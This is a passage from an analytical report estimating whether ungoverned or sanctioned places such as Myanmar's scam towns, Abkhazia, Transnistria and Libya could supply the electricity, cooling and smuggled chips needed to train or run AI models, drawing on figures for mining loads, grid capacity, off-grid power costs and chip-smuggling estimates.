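Abkhazia's power company, Chernomorenergo, disconnected 15 mines at the end of 2018 and put their combined load at 8.95 MW, an average of about 600 kW each. In northern Kosovo, where residents of the Serb-majority municipalities had not paid for electricity for two decades, police seized 272 machines in one operation in January 2022. Bitcoin machines of that period drew between about 1.4 and 3.3 kW, so the seized machines together needed 0.4 to 0.9 MW.

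Libya's load, estimated less directly, was about 70 MW in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country had about 0.6% of the world's bitcoin mining that year, when the whole network used around 12,000 MW. The Libya figure is the weakest in the table because Cambridge relies partly on miners' internet addresses, which miners often disguise.

Iran is sanctioned but not ungoverned. It is a useful comparison because sanctions restrict what its miners can buy, as they might for a haven, and its mines are by far the largest in this section. A Chinese-Iranian site at Rafsanjan, which the authorities shut during the blackouts of January 2021, had a capacity of 175 MW. In 2025, an Iranian electricity official estimated that 427,000 machines were running nationwide, nearly all without a licence, and that they drew about 1,400 MW. That is about 3.3 kW a machine, which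 is plausible for mining hardware.

| Place | Date | Load | What it covers | H100-equivalents the power could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Kosovo | January 2022 | 0.4–0.9 MW | Machines from one police seizure | 300–600 |
| Abkhazia | December 2018 | 9 MW | 15 mines | 6,300 |
| Libya | 2021 | About 70 MW | All bitcoin mining in the country | 49,000 |
| Iran, Rafsanjan | January 2021 | 175 MW | One licensed site | 120,000 |
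| Iran, nationwide | 2025 | About 1,400 MW | Some 427,000 machines | 1 million |
| Transnistria | – | Not established | – | – |

Transnistria, the breakaway strip of Moldova, legalised mining in 2018 and had cheap electricity from the Cuciurgan power station, which burned Russian gas. The station's capacity is about 2,500 MW, a lot for a small territory, but we can't infer from this how much power miners used. The cheap supply also depended on Moscow, and when Russian gas stopped arriving in January 2025, Transnistria had rolling blackouts and most of its industry shut down.

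The official estimates may be too high, because the Abkhazian and Iranian authorities were both trying to explain power shortages and miners were convenient to blame. Even if the estimates are right, the large national totals are spread over many sites. Abkhazia's 9 MW came from 15 sites, each with enough power for about 400 H100-equivalents, and the unlicensed machines in Iran are mostly in homes, workshops and farm buildings. Scattered sites like these could run separate copies of a finished model, but a single cluster needs its power in one place. Only Rafsanjan had enough power on one site for a 100,000-chip campus, and the Iranian government had licensed it.

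### What a mine could pass on to AI

A mine's most valuable asset is usually its power connection, because a line and substation able to deliver 10 MW can take years to arrange. An AI operator could also reuse the transformers, since bitcoin machines and AI servers both run on roughly 200 to 240 volts. The existing building, internal wiring and fences would save some time too.

Miners in governed countries have converted sites to AI computing on a large scale. In June 2024, the American bitcoin miner Core Scientific agreed to refit about 200 MW of its sites for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The conversion required substantial rebuilding, and the companies had a grid with a functioning market and courts to enforce the contract.

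A mine's cooling is only partly reusable. Many mines blow outside air through the hall, and common bitcoin machines tolerate intake air of up to 40°C. NVIDIA's limit for its eight-chip H100 server is 30°C, which Myawaddy exceeds on most afternoons in the hot season. A converted mine there would need chillers, which would use some of the power that had been going to the machines. It would probably also need batteries and backup generators, because a power cut interrupts service to a model's customers and erases whatever a training run has computed since it last saved its progress, whereas a miner loses only the coins the machines would have earned during the outage. Mines also need very little internet capacity.

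Bitcoin mining machines cannot be used for AI because their chips perform one fixed calculation and cannot be reprogrammed to do the multiplications that AI models require. Some older mines are a partial exception. Until September 2022, people mined ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, on ordinary graphics cards, which can run AI models. But most of those cards have too little memory for a large model, and the connections between them in a mine are too slow for serious training.

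Whoever converts a bitcoin mine must buy all the accelerators, which cost far more than the machines they replace. The 9 MW that Abkhazia disconnected would run about 2,800 modern bitcoin machines, worth perhaps $7 million at $2,500 each. The same power would supply 6,300 H100-equivalents. Those would cost roughly $250 million at about $40,000 each for chip and server, the price implied by Patel and Nishball's estimate for a 100,000-chip cluster.

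## Frontier training runs against the grids of fragile states

Shwe Kokko had an 8 MW connection, and all of Thailand's cross-border contracts totaled 44 MW. Whether that much power could train a useful model depends largely on the model's age. The power needed for the largest training runs more than doubles every year, while the power needed to repeat a given run falls as chips improve.

### How FLOP become megawatts

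A training run is a fixed amount of arithmetic, and finishing it sooner takes more chips running at once. Its power therefore depends on the total FLOP, the length of the run, the useful speed of each chip, and the electricity each chip needs, counting its share of the server and the cooling:

site power = FLOP ÷ run length in seconds ÷ useful operations per second per chip × power per chip

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (rounded from Patel and Nishball's estimate) over some 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, so the cluster had to do about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. At the working rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per H100, the same run would need about 6,100 H100s to finish in the same time. At 1.4 kW each, they would draw about 8.5 MW.

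OpenAI trained GPT-4 on older chips and needed far more power. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, and Epoch AI, puts the cluster at 22 MW. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates about 30 MW for 25,000 chips. By either estimate, the next generation of chips cut the power needed for the same run by more than half.

The formula also works for a much larger run. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and perhaps 120 days, according to EPRI. The formula gives 96,000 H100s and 135 MW. xAI had at least 100,000 H100s in Memphis, with a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

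An operator who is short of power can train for longer. Among recent large models with published durations, the longest run was 180 days, for Falcon-180B, and most developers stop at around 100. Rahman calculated the limit, which is the point past which a later start with better chips would overtake the run. IFP puts it at about 14 months, and Epoch AI puts it at about nine, twice Rahman's figure for today's pace. An operator in a haven who doubts they will ever get better chips has less reason to wait, so these limits constrain them somewhat less than they constrain a company in California.

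A run also takes longer if the chips are idle more of the time. IFP reports that OpenAI got 20% of peak performance from the cluster that trained GPT-3 in 2020 and 33% from the one that trained GPT-4. A new team in a border town might do no better than OpenAI did in 2020, and at 20% it would need twice as many chips as the formula gives, or twice as much time.

### How fast the frontier is moving

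Epoch AI finds that the power needed for frontier training has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and the largest runs had passed 100 MW when it published that figure in 2025. Training compute grew faster, by a factor of four to five a year, but longer runs and more efficient chips limited the growth in power. EPRI divides fourfold annual growth in compute by 1.26 for duration and 1.4 for chip efficiency, and gets 2.27, close to the observed trend.

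The same study forecasts that the largest runs will draw 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The lower end continues the historical trend, while the higher end assumes that developers can no longer lengthen runs, so they build bigger clusters instead. The study did not model whether anyone could supply that much electricity, and it casts doubt on whether the highest figures are achievable. It also notes that developers who can't lengthen runs might accept slower growth in compute, which would keep power demand down.

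The largest sites have kept growing since September 2026, when Colossus 2 had 946 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that New Carlisle grew from 910 to 1,037 MW on 19 October, and OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, from 618 to 824 MW on 1 November. Later in November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, the largest on both measures. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, so Colossus 2 as a whole may need 1.5 GW or more.

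These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, a margin larger than the gap between first and second place. There could also be a larger, unidentified site, since Epoch AI thinks its database covers about 45% of the world's AI computing.

Owners often divide a campus among several jobs, so a site's capacity can overstate the size of its largest training run. If the largest runs drew about 100 MW in early 2025 and grew at the forecast rates, they would now draw roughly 400 to 650 MW. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because developers have generally not published the FLOP, run length, chip count or power behind the closed models of 2026. The largest run in Epoch AI's data in July 2026 was still Grok 4, from a year earlier, which outsiders estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

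According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory to have stated its computing capacity over time in units of power. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Those figures cover everything the company runs, including the machines that answer customers' questions, so they don't measure the power used by a single training run.

### What the grids of fragile states can supply

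A country's installed capacity is what its power stations could produce if all of them worked and had fuel. Available capacity is what they can produce now, and in a country at war it may be less than half of installed capacity. Peak demand is the most power that customers want at one time. The table compares all three with a 150 MW training run, the size of Grok 3's. The figures are rounded and range in date from before Yemen's war to about 2024. Published estimates for the same country sometimes differ by a factor of two or more, so only large differences are meaningful.

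| Place | Installed (MW) | Available (MW) | Peak demand (MW) | What a 150 MW run would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | About 10,000 | 5,000–8,000 | 7,000–8,500 | 2–3% of available power |
| Myanmar | About 7,000 | About 3,000 | About 5,000 | 5% of available power |
| Transnistria | About 2,500 | Depends on gas deliveries | A few hundred | 6% of installed capacity |
| Yemen | About 1,500 before the war | Well under 1,000 | 1,200–1,500 before the war | At least 15% of available power |
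| Haiti | 300–450 | 150–200 | About 500 | Most or all of available power |
| Somalia | 120–350, on separate local networks | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | At least 40% of installed capacity |
| South Sudan | About 130 | 33 from Juba's main plant when it opened in 2019 | No reliable figure | More than everything installed |

Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan could not have powered Grok 3's training without cutting off electricity to most of each country. Somalia has no national grid, only private companies running diesel generators for their own neighbourhoods, so nobody there could bring 150 MW to one place. The building that Epoch AI counted as coming online in Abilene on 1 November added 206 MW, about as much as Haiti's power stations can deliver at best.

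Libya and Myanmar are different. xAI's cluster drew about 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand, according to EPRI, and an AI site would take about the same share of Myanmar's available power. Memphis had power to spare, but Myanmar's power stations meet perhaps three-fifths of demand, so every megawatt for an AI site would come from somebody else's supply. This obstacle is more political than physical, and Karen State's growing supply suggests the army may have favoured some areas before.

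The harder problem for a militia is that it does not control the grid. In Myanmar, the army's ministry runs the power stations, and fighting has cut the line to Myawaddy. In Libya, one state company still runs the network across areas held by rival forces. An armed group there can seize a substation but can't easily make power stations hundreds of kilometres away keep supplying it.

Two breakaway regions have large power stations on their territory. Transnistria's Cuciurgan plant was built in Soviet times to supply a much larger area, and its nameplate capacity would be enough for Colossus 2. But its output collapsed with the Russian gas deliveries, which Transnistria had not been paying for. Abkhazia holds the turbines of the Enguri hydroelectric plant, which can produce about 1,300 MW when the reservoir is full. The dam is on the Georgian side, the two sides share the output, and Abkhazia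 has had long blackouts in winter, when the water is low. In both places the electricity depends on somebody outside the territory, who could cut it off without sending in police.

Of the grids in the table, only Libya's could supply the low forecast of 4 GW for 2030, and that would take at least half of its available power. The high forecast of 16 GW is well above Libya's installed capacity. A weak grid does not by itself rule out a training run, since operators can install their own gas turbines, as Colossus 2 already has. Getting the fuel and machinery is a separate problem.

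### GPT-4 and Grok 4 on 8 megawatts

If someone took over Shwe Kokko's 8 MW connection, turned off everything else in the town and managed to get enough H100s there, the connection could power 5,600 of them at 700 chips per megawatt. At the working rate, they would do 2.24 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

The hall could repeat GPT-4's training run, the most demanding of early 2023 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in 103 days, about as long as OpenAI took. Repeating Grok 4's, the most demanding known run of mid-2025 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 2,580 days, or just over seven years. On a normal training schedule, the hall could supply less than a twentieth of the compute Grok 4 used.

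Newer chips use less power for the same amount of computing, but the savings are not nearly enough. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, draws 1,000 watts instead of 700 and does 127% more arithmetic. EPRI puts the efficiency gain at 62%. That is consistent with Colossus 2, which needs 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with about 1.4 kW for H100s.

A haven that could get only Chinese accelerators would have about two-thirds of the computing power that H100s would provide for the same electricity. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, mostly uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment needs 170 MW to match 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent.

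| Site | H100-equivalents | GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MW, Huawei Ascend | 3,800 | 5 months | 10 years |
| 8 MW, H100 | 5,600 | 103 days | 7 years |
| 8 MW, B200 | 9,100 | 64 days | 4.4 years |
| 44 MW, H100 | 31,000 | 19 days | 15 months |
| 44 MW, B200 | 50,000 | 12 days | 9.5 months |

The 44 MW rows are generous, because Thailand's contracts spread that power over 21 connections. At 44 MW, training Grok 4 on H100s would take slightly longer than 14 months, the point beyond which IFP thinks a developer should have waited before starting the run. With B200s it would take a little over nine months, which is slow but not unreasonable.

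Training in 8-bit numbers could shorten these times. EPRI notes that it doubles efficiency in theory but probably gives less in practice. With the 1.7-fold gain that the best runs imply, a 44 MW site with B200s could repeat Grok 4's training run in under six months, while the 8 MW site would still need two and a half years. All these times assume that the power never fails and that the cluster runs as well as those of the leading laboratories. If it ran at only 20% of peak performance, as in GPT-3's training, the 16-bit times would double.

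### Old frontiers come closer while the current one recedes

A site with a fixed power supply can add computing only as fast as its chips become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts that improvement at roughly 40% a year. An operator in Shwe Kokko who replaced every chip every year, at enormous expense, would therefore have 1.4 times as much computing each year, while the largest training runs grew more than fourfold. The site's computing relative to those runs would fall by about two-thirds a year, and faster if the operator kept the same H100s.

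The RAND Forecasting Initiative, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The 8 MW hall would need 14 years to complete such a run with H100s. Training runs could grow larger still. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about 450 times as many as the hall would hold.

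Models behind the frontier are easier to train, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. EPRI cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result has fallen about threefold a year. If that rate held exactly, matching GPT-4 three years later would take one twenty-seventh of the original FLOP, and the 8 MW hall could do it in four days. I would not rely on the exact number, because the estimate is an average over a decade and assumes a team that knows the latest methods.

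The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 MW, and the model equalled or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests with around a tenth of the training compute. The scam town of Shwe Kokko had more than twice as much power as DeepSeek used. By this measure, its connection was large enough in 2025 to train a model close to the best that anyone had published.

DeepSeek had a large team of researchers and the machines for their experiments, and the town did not. The 3 MW covers only the final training run, which comes after many trial runs. Developers who copy known methods should need fewer trials. Epoch AI tested this with the accounts of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that only one fitted the idea.

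It is also becoming less clear how much a large first stage of training matters. In November 2026 OpenAI published scores for how well its models predict text before any later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same, so most of the progress between them came from later training, including training to reason. OpenAI's test set was small, and the scores may not be comparable across models. If thezvi is right, an operator who could repeat GPT-4's first stage on 8 MW might produce a much better model than GPT-4, provided it had the skill and extra computing for the later stages. However, the scores began improving again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI has not said how much computing that took.

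## Power and cooling without a grid: diesel, solar and gas

An AI site in a haven that can't rely on a grid has to generate its own electricity by burning diesel, installing solar panels and batteries, or putting generators next to an oil well that would otherwise burn off its gas. Diesel and solar can supply 1 MW almost anywhere trucks can reach. At 100 MW, diesel needs a constant stream of tankers and solar needs several square kilometres of land, while gas works only where there is an oil field.

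| Constant load | H100-equivalents | Diesel per day | Solar panels and land | Batteries | Gas per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 700 | 6,500 litres | 6–9 MW on 7–10 hectares | 20 MWh | 0.25 million cubic feet |
| 10 MW | 7,000 | 65,000 litres (two tankers) | 60–90 MW on 70–100 hectares | 200 MWh | 2.5 million cubic feet |
| 100 MW | 70,000 | 650,000 litres (22 tankers) | 600–900 MW on 700–1,000 hectares | 2,000 MWh | 25 million cubic feet |

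### Diesel

A diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. A 1 MW load uses 24,000 kWh a day, or about 6,500 litres of fuel, so a 30,000-litre road tanker would supply it for four or five days. A 100 MW site would need a tanker almost every hour.

Shwe Kokko gives some idea of how much fuel can reach a militia's territory, because the town kept growing after it lost its 8 MW connection. If generators had replaced all of that power, they would have burned about 52,000 litres a day, a little under two tankers. The town may well have used less. Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar’s cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown* describes compounds near Myawaddy in 2023 that kept working on generators but had less power for lighting. A 10 MW AI site would therefore need more fuel than the whole town probably did, and a 100 MW site at least twelve times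 as much.

According to Justice For Myanmar, large amounts of generator fuel have come from Thailand, because trucking it from inside Myanmar means crossing conflict areas and paying people off along the way. The group saw evidence that a subsidiary of Thailand's state oil company had supplied a militia-owned business that sold electricity to the compounds. When Thailand cut the power in February 2025, it also suspended fuel exports to the area. An operator who switches to diesel to avoid relying on Thai power lines may therefore end up relying on Thai fuel. Storage helps only for a while. A month's reserve is about 200,000 litres at 1 MW, which a few large tanks can hold, but 2 million litres at 10 MW.

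Diesel cost about a dollar a litre at Thai pumps in 2025. At that price, the fuel for one kWh costs 27 cents, and maintenance brings the total to roughly 30 cents. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* (Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure for rented generators in the United States, at more than 30 cents per kWh. Fuel that has passed through a war zone would cost more, and each extra dollar a litre adds 27 cents per kWh. At 30 cents per kWh, a year of constant running costs $2.6 million at 1 MW and $260 million at 100 MW.

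### Solar panels and batteries

Panels produce their rated output only in full sun. Around Myawaddy, a day's sunlight is equivalent to roughly five hours of full sun on average over the year, and perhaps three and a half in the monsoon. Heat, dirt, wiring and batteries waste about a fifth of the output. Supplying 24 MWh a day therefore takes about 6 MW of panels in an average month (24 ÷ 5 ÷ 0.8) and nearly 9 MW in the monsoon. At about 1.2 hectares per megawatt, the panels would cover 7 to 10 hectares.

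The panels can run the site directly for about eight hours a day, so batteries must cover the other sixteen. That takes 16 MWh, or about 20 MWh with some margin for wear. A battery this size fits in four or five shipping containers, but it can power the site for only one night. To run through several dark days in a row, the site would need either far more batteries or a diesel generator, and the generator is much cheaper.

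These figures agree fairly well with those in Vernon's *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, which calculates the cheapest mix of power sources for a 100 MW data center in several American cities. Generators typically supply about 1% of the year's electricity in that mix. The site would need 526 MW of panels in Yuma, Arizona, one of the sunniest cities in the country, and 851 MW in San Antonio, Texas. That is 5.3 to 8.5 MW of panels per megawatt of load, compared with 6 to 9 MW for Myawaddy.

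American buyers may still do better with less solar. pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports on a study by Baranko and colleagues, which found that a system with 44% solar was economically viable for training. A system with up to 90% solar was viable for customers who wanted to limit their emissions. Gas, which is cheap in the United States, supplied the rest. S&P Global (2026) estimates that electricity in Texas costs $61 per MWh from a large gas plant and $130 from solar panels with batteries.

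In most havens the backup fuel would be diesel, at about $300 per MWh, so solar should be worth using for most of the load. A 10 MW site that got 90% of its electricity from solar panels would need a tanker of diesel every four or five days instead of two a day. A 100 MW site with the same share of solar would need about two a day.

The obstacles to solar are land, money and supply. Justice For Myanmar says some of the larger compounds around Myawaddy cover more than 100 hectares. Panels for 10 MW would cover about as much ground as one of those compounds, and panels for 100 MW about ten times as much. Vernon puts the cost of the Yuma system at around $7,000 per kilowatt of load, or $7 million per megawatt, after an American tax credit that a militia would not get. Panels could also become difficult to buy. Justice For Myanmar mentions reports in early 2025 that Thailand might ban exports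 of them to the border region.

Few people have run AI this way. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025), which argues for building off-grid sites that run mostly on solar, says the approach is unproven and needs real-world testing. One small example is an off-grid system that the cloud company Crusoe built with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos, described in Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. According to Redwood's launch announcement, it had 63 MWh of used car batteries for about 2,000 AI chips. At 1.4 kW a chip, that is about 22 MWh of storage per megawatt of load, close to the estimate above.

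### Gas that oil producers burn off

Oil usually comes out of the ground with some natural gas. Where no pipeline connects the well to a buyer, producers often burn this gas on site, which is called flaring. A generator could use it instead. The World Bank's *Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2024) assumes an energy content of 1,020 British thermal units per cubic foot, so a million cubic feet holds about 300,000 kWh of heat. A generator turns about a third of that into electricity, so a million cubic feet a day could supply about 4 MW continuously.

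By this rule, the world's flares could supply around 65,000 MW. The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) estimates that producers flared 167 billion cubic metres (bcm) of gas in 2025, the most since 2019. Satellites detect about 10,000 flares a year, according to the World Bank's *Global Flaring and Methane Reduction Partnership (GFMR)* page, so the average flare could power a site of about 6 MW, though a few very large flares burn much more gas than a typical well does.

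Most of this gas is in countries whose governments control their oil fields. *Russia, Iran lead surge in gas flaring* (Anyaogu, 2026) reports that Russia, Iran and Iraq together burned about 84 bcm in 2025, half the world total. Libya is the most important exception. According to the World Bank's 2024 report, Libyan flaring rose by 1.4 bcm, or 25%, in 2023, which implies a total of about 7 bcm. That would be enough to generate about 2,700 MW, at least a third of what Libya's power stations can deliver now. A 100 MW site would need less than 4% of that gas.

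The same report's list of the thirty largest flaring countries also includes Syria, where producers burn an unusually large amount of gas per barrel of oil. The list does not include Myanmar, Yemen, Somalia, South Sudan or Haiti, nor does it include Georgia and Moldova, from which Abkhazia and Transnistria broke away. Some of these countries may have a few usable flares, but a syndicate in Myawaddy would have to move to another country to get large amounts of cheap gas, and it would then need a new protector.

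The supply of flared gas also stops when oil production stops. In August 2024, the authorities in eastern Libya ordered oil fields to close during a dispute over the central bank, and production did not resume fully until October. Other buyers may also take some of the gas. Libya's state oil company says it has cut flaring by more than 100 million cubic feet a day, according to Newsbase's *Libya cuts gas flaring by 100mn cubic feet per day*. That gas could generate about 400 MW, and the company intends to send it to power plants and petrochemical works.

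Companies in the United States have already run computers on flared gas, but mostly at small sites. Cunningham (2021) described bitcoin mines in shipping containers on remote well pads in North Dakota and Montana. More recently, the bitcoin miner MARA completed a 25 MW mine that runs on flared gas and, according to Data Center Dynamics, is spread across wellheads in Texas and North Dakota. The article gives the mine's gas use as 5,000 cubic feet a day, but the correct figure must be 5 million, since 5,000 would run only about 20 kW.

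Crusoe also ran AI chips on flared gas. The investment-research firm Sacra counted 86 of the company's mobile data centers at 30 sites, about three containers per site, and Data Center Dynamics reported that flare-gas sites powered a significant part of Crusoe's cloud service. Crusoe then turned to permanent buildings, and in March 2025 it announced the sale of its flare-gas mining business. Walzel (2026) writes that Crusoe now relies almost entirely on new gas generation. Flared gas can therefore power AI at the scale of containers, but Crusoe had access to ordinary gas supplies and preferred them once it wanted large sites.

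A site that runs on generators needs spare capacity, whatever the fuel. S&P Global uses common estimates that a gas plant is out of action 9% of the time, or almost 33 days a year, with 2% for breakdowns and 7% for planned maintenance. A site with several smaller engines can service them in turn, but it has to buy more engines than it needs at any moment. Large turbines are also hard to get. In *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues warn that American data center plans overlook likely delays in getting them.

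### Getting rid of the heat

Practically all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, so a 1 MW site gives off as much heat as about 500 domestic heaters running constantly. In an air-cooled hall, fans blow cool air over metal fins attached to the chips. When the outside air is too warm, the operator needs a chiller, a large air conditioner whose refrigerant absorbs heat indoors and releases it outdoors. The chiller's compressor has to work harder in hotter weather.

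Liquid cooling pumps coolant through metal plates pressed against the chips. Liquid carries much more heat than air, and some recent servers accept coolant at about 45°C. Outdoor radiators with fans can usually cool it to that temperature without a chiller, even in Myawaddy's hot season. But the plates don't touch every component, so some heat still goes into the air, and the system adds pumps, fittings and a risk of leaks. Most servers with the older H100 chip are air-cooled, so an operator who could get only older chips would need more chilling as well as more electricity per calculation.

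Cooling towers reduce the electricity needed for cooling by evaporating water. Each litre carries away about 0.68 kWh of heat, so removing 1 MW of heat takes about 35,000 litres a day, more than five times the volume of diesel that a 1 MW generator burns. Myawaddy is on a river that could easily supply this. At a desert oil field in Libya, a 10 MW site cooled this way would need about 350,000 litres a day, from wells or a dozen tanker loads.

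Humidity makes evaporation less effective. In the monsoon, a cooling tower near Myawaddy would produce water at close to 30°C, which is too warm to keep air below the 30°C limit for NVIDIA's eight-chip server, so the operator would still need chillers. Any pipe colder than about 25°C would drip with condensation. Dust clogs filters and coats the fins, which makes the fans work harder and the chips run hotter, and damp dust can corrode or short-circuit electronics. Diesel generators add soot, so the site has to keep their exhaust away from the air intakes.

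The working figure of 1.4 kW per H100-equivalent allows about 20% for cooling and other losses. If cooling and losses added 60%, which is plausible for a badly designed hall in a hot country, 1 MW of generation would run about 525 H100s instead of 700. Keeping all 700 running would take another 2,200 litres of diesel a day. Newkirk and colleagues calculated cooling separately for each location when they compared off-grid and grid power across the continental United States, and differences in cooling demand should matter more in the tropics. Solar has an advantage because chillers work hardest on hot afternoons, when panels usually produce well.

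### Dear electricity stops mining before it stops AI

At 30 cents per kWh, one H100-equivalent uses about $3,700 of electricity a year (1.4 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.30). The chip and its share of the server cost about $40,000, or $10,000 a year if they last four years. Using diesel power at 30 cents instead of gas power at 6 cents would therefore raise the yearly cost, excluding staff and buildings, from about $10,700 to $13,700, an increase of a little more than a quarter.

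The economics are very different for bitcoin mining. A modern machine costs about $2,500 and draws about 3.2 kW, so at 30 cents per kWh its electricity costs $8,400 a year, more than three times its purchase price. In 2025, such a machine earned roughly 8 to 14 cents per kWh, or $2,300 to $4,000 a year, so a miner paying 30 cents would lose money even if the machines were free.

| Price per kWh | Possible source | One H100-equivalent: power per year | With hardware | One bitcoin machine: power per year |
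|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.06 | Gas plant in Texas | $740 | $10,700 | $1,700 |
| $0.13 | Solar and batteries in Texas | $1,600 | $11,600 | $3,600 |
| $0.30 | Diesel at $1 a litre | $3,700 | $13,700 | $8,400 |
| $0.85 | Diesel at $3 a litre | $10,400 | $20,400 | $24,000 |

How much an AI operator can pay for power depends on what the computing is worth. A chip that earned $2 an hour and was busy all year would bring in about $17,500. The operator could then pay up to about 60 cents per kWh and still cover the hardware, more than four times the price at which mining became unprofitable in 2025. If the chip were busy only 60% of the time, it would earn $10,500, and the operator would lose money even at 6 cents per kWh. For an AI business, finding enough work for the chips can matter more than the price of electricity. A syndicate that used the chips for its own fraud would compare their cost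 with the extra money the fraud brought in.

Older chips make the comparison less favourable to AI. The A100, the H100's predecessor, needs about twice as much electricity for the same computing, which costs about $7,400 a year per H100-equivalent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. If an operator bought A100s cheaply second-hand, electricity could become the largest cost, as it is for a miner.

Cheap but erratic electricity suits a cryptocurrency miner better than an AI operator, because a miner loses little in an outage. Adam Swick, chief growth officer of the bitcoin miner MARA, told Data Center Dynamics that the flexibility of mining let the company take its machines to the wellhead, and that ordinary data centers could not easily do the same because of their "grid reliance and high uptime requirements". MARA says its flare-gas sites have the lowest energy cost per bitcoin in its fleet. A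 cryptocurrency mine in a breakaway region is therefore weak evidence that the same power supply could keep an AI service running.

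## Whether smuggled chips could reach such places in quantity

A haven with enough electricity would still have to import every accelerator. Shwe Kokko's old 8 MW connection could have powered about 5,600 H100s. Smugglers have moved far more chips than that, but nearly all the known shipments went to China, which, unlike a valley held by a militia, has dealers, technicians and thousands of companies that want the chips.

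### Why accelerators are hard to buy

Factories make an accelerator by joining a processor and fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC makes nearly all the processors and does most of the packaging. Epoch AI finds that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory, by value, in 2025. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

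Production can't grow quickly, because a new chip factory usually takes two to four years to build. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC has run the production lines for the newest AI chips near or above their planned capacity since late 2025. Customers have already booked all the output of an Arizona factory that TSMC has not started building. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three memory makers, said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

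American export law is a further barrier. When the United States updated its controls on China in October 2023, it began requiring a licence to sell advanced accelerators to more than 40 other countries, including Myanmar, Libya, Georgia and Moldova. The rules therefore also cover Abkhazia and Transnistria. The United States has sanctioned the Karen National Army since May 2025, so a company could be penalised for selling it even otherwise legal products.

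The rules for China have changed several times. In April 2025, Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, then lifted the restriction in July. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that Nvidia then made about 250,000 of the more powerful H200 before pausing in March 2026 to wait for Beijing's approval. If legal sales to China grow, fewer Chinese companies will need smugglers, and some dealers might start looking for other customers.

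### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

The most influential estimate, from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), also published by CNAS, is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nobody has counted the shipments, so they extrapolated from press reports, multiplying quantities such as the number of dealers by the number of chips each dealer sells in a year. As a check, they searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though some of the listings were probably fake.

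In 2023, the same two researchers thought there was about an even chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate is eleven times that number.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the work to the end of 2025 and estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or went to China. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up to about 530,000 H100-equivalents by assuming that investigators detect only about a quarter of the trade, a rate based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

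The second method starts from the Chinese market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales per dealer, added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, and got about 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
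| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its second method from CNAS. The estimates also depend heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which is close to a guess. If they detect 80% of it, the true total is not much higher than the amount alleged, but if they detect 10%, it is several times higher.

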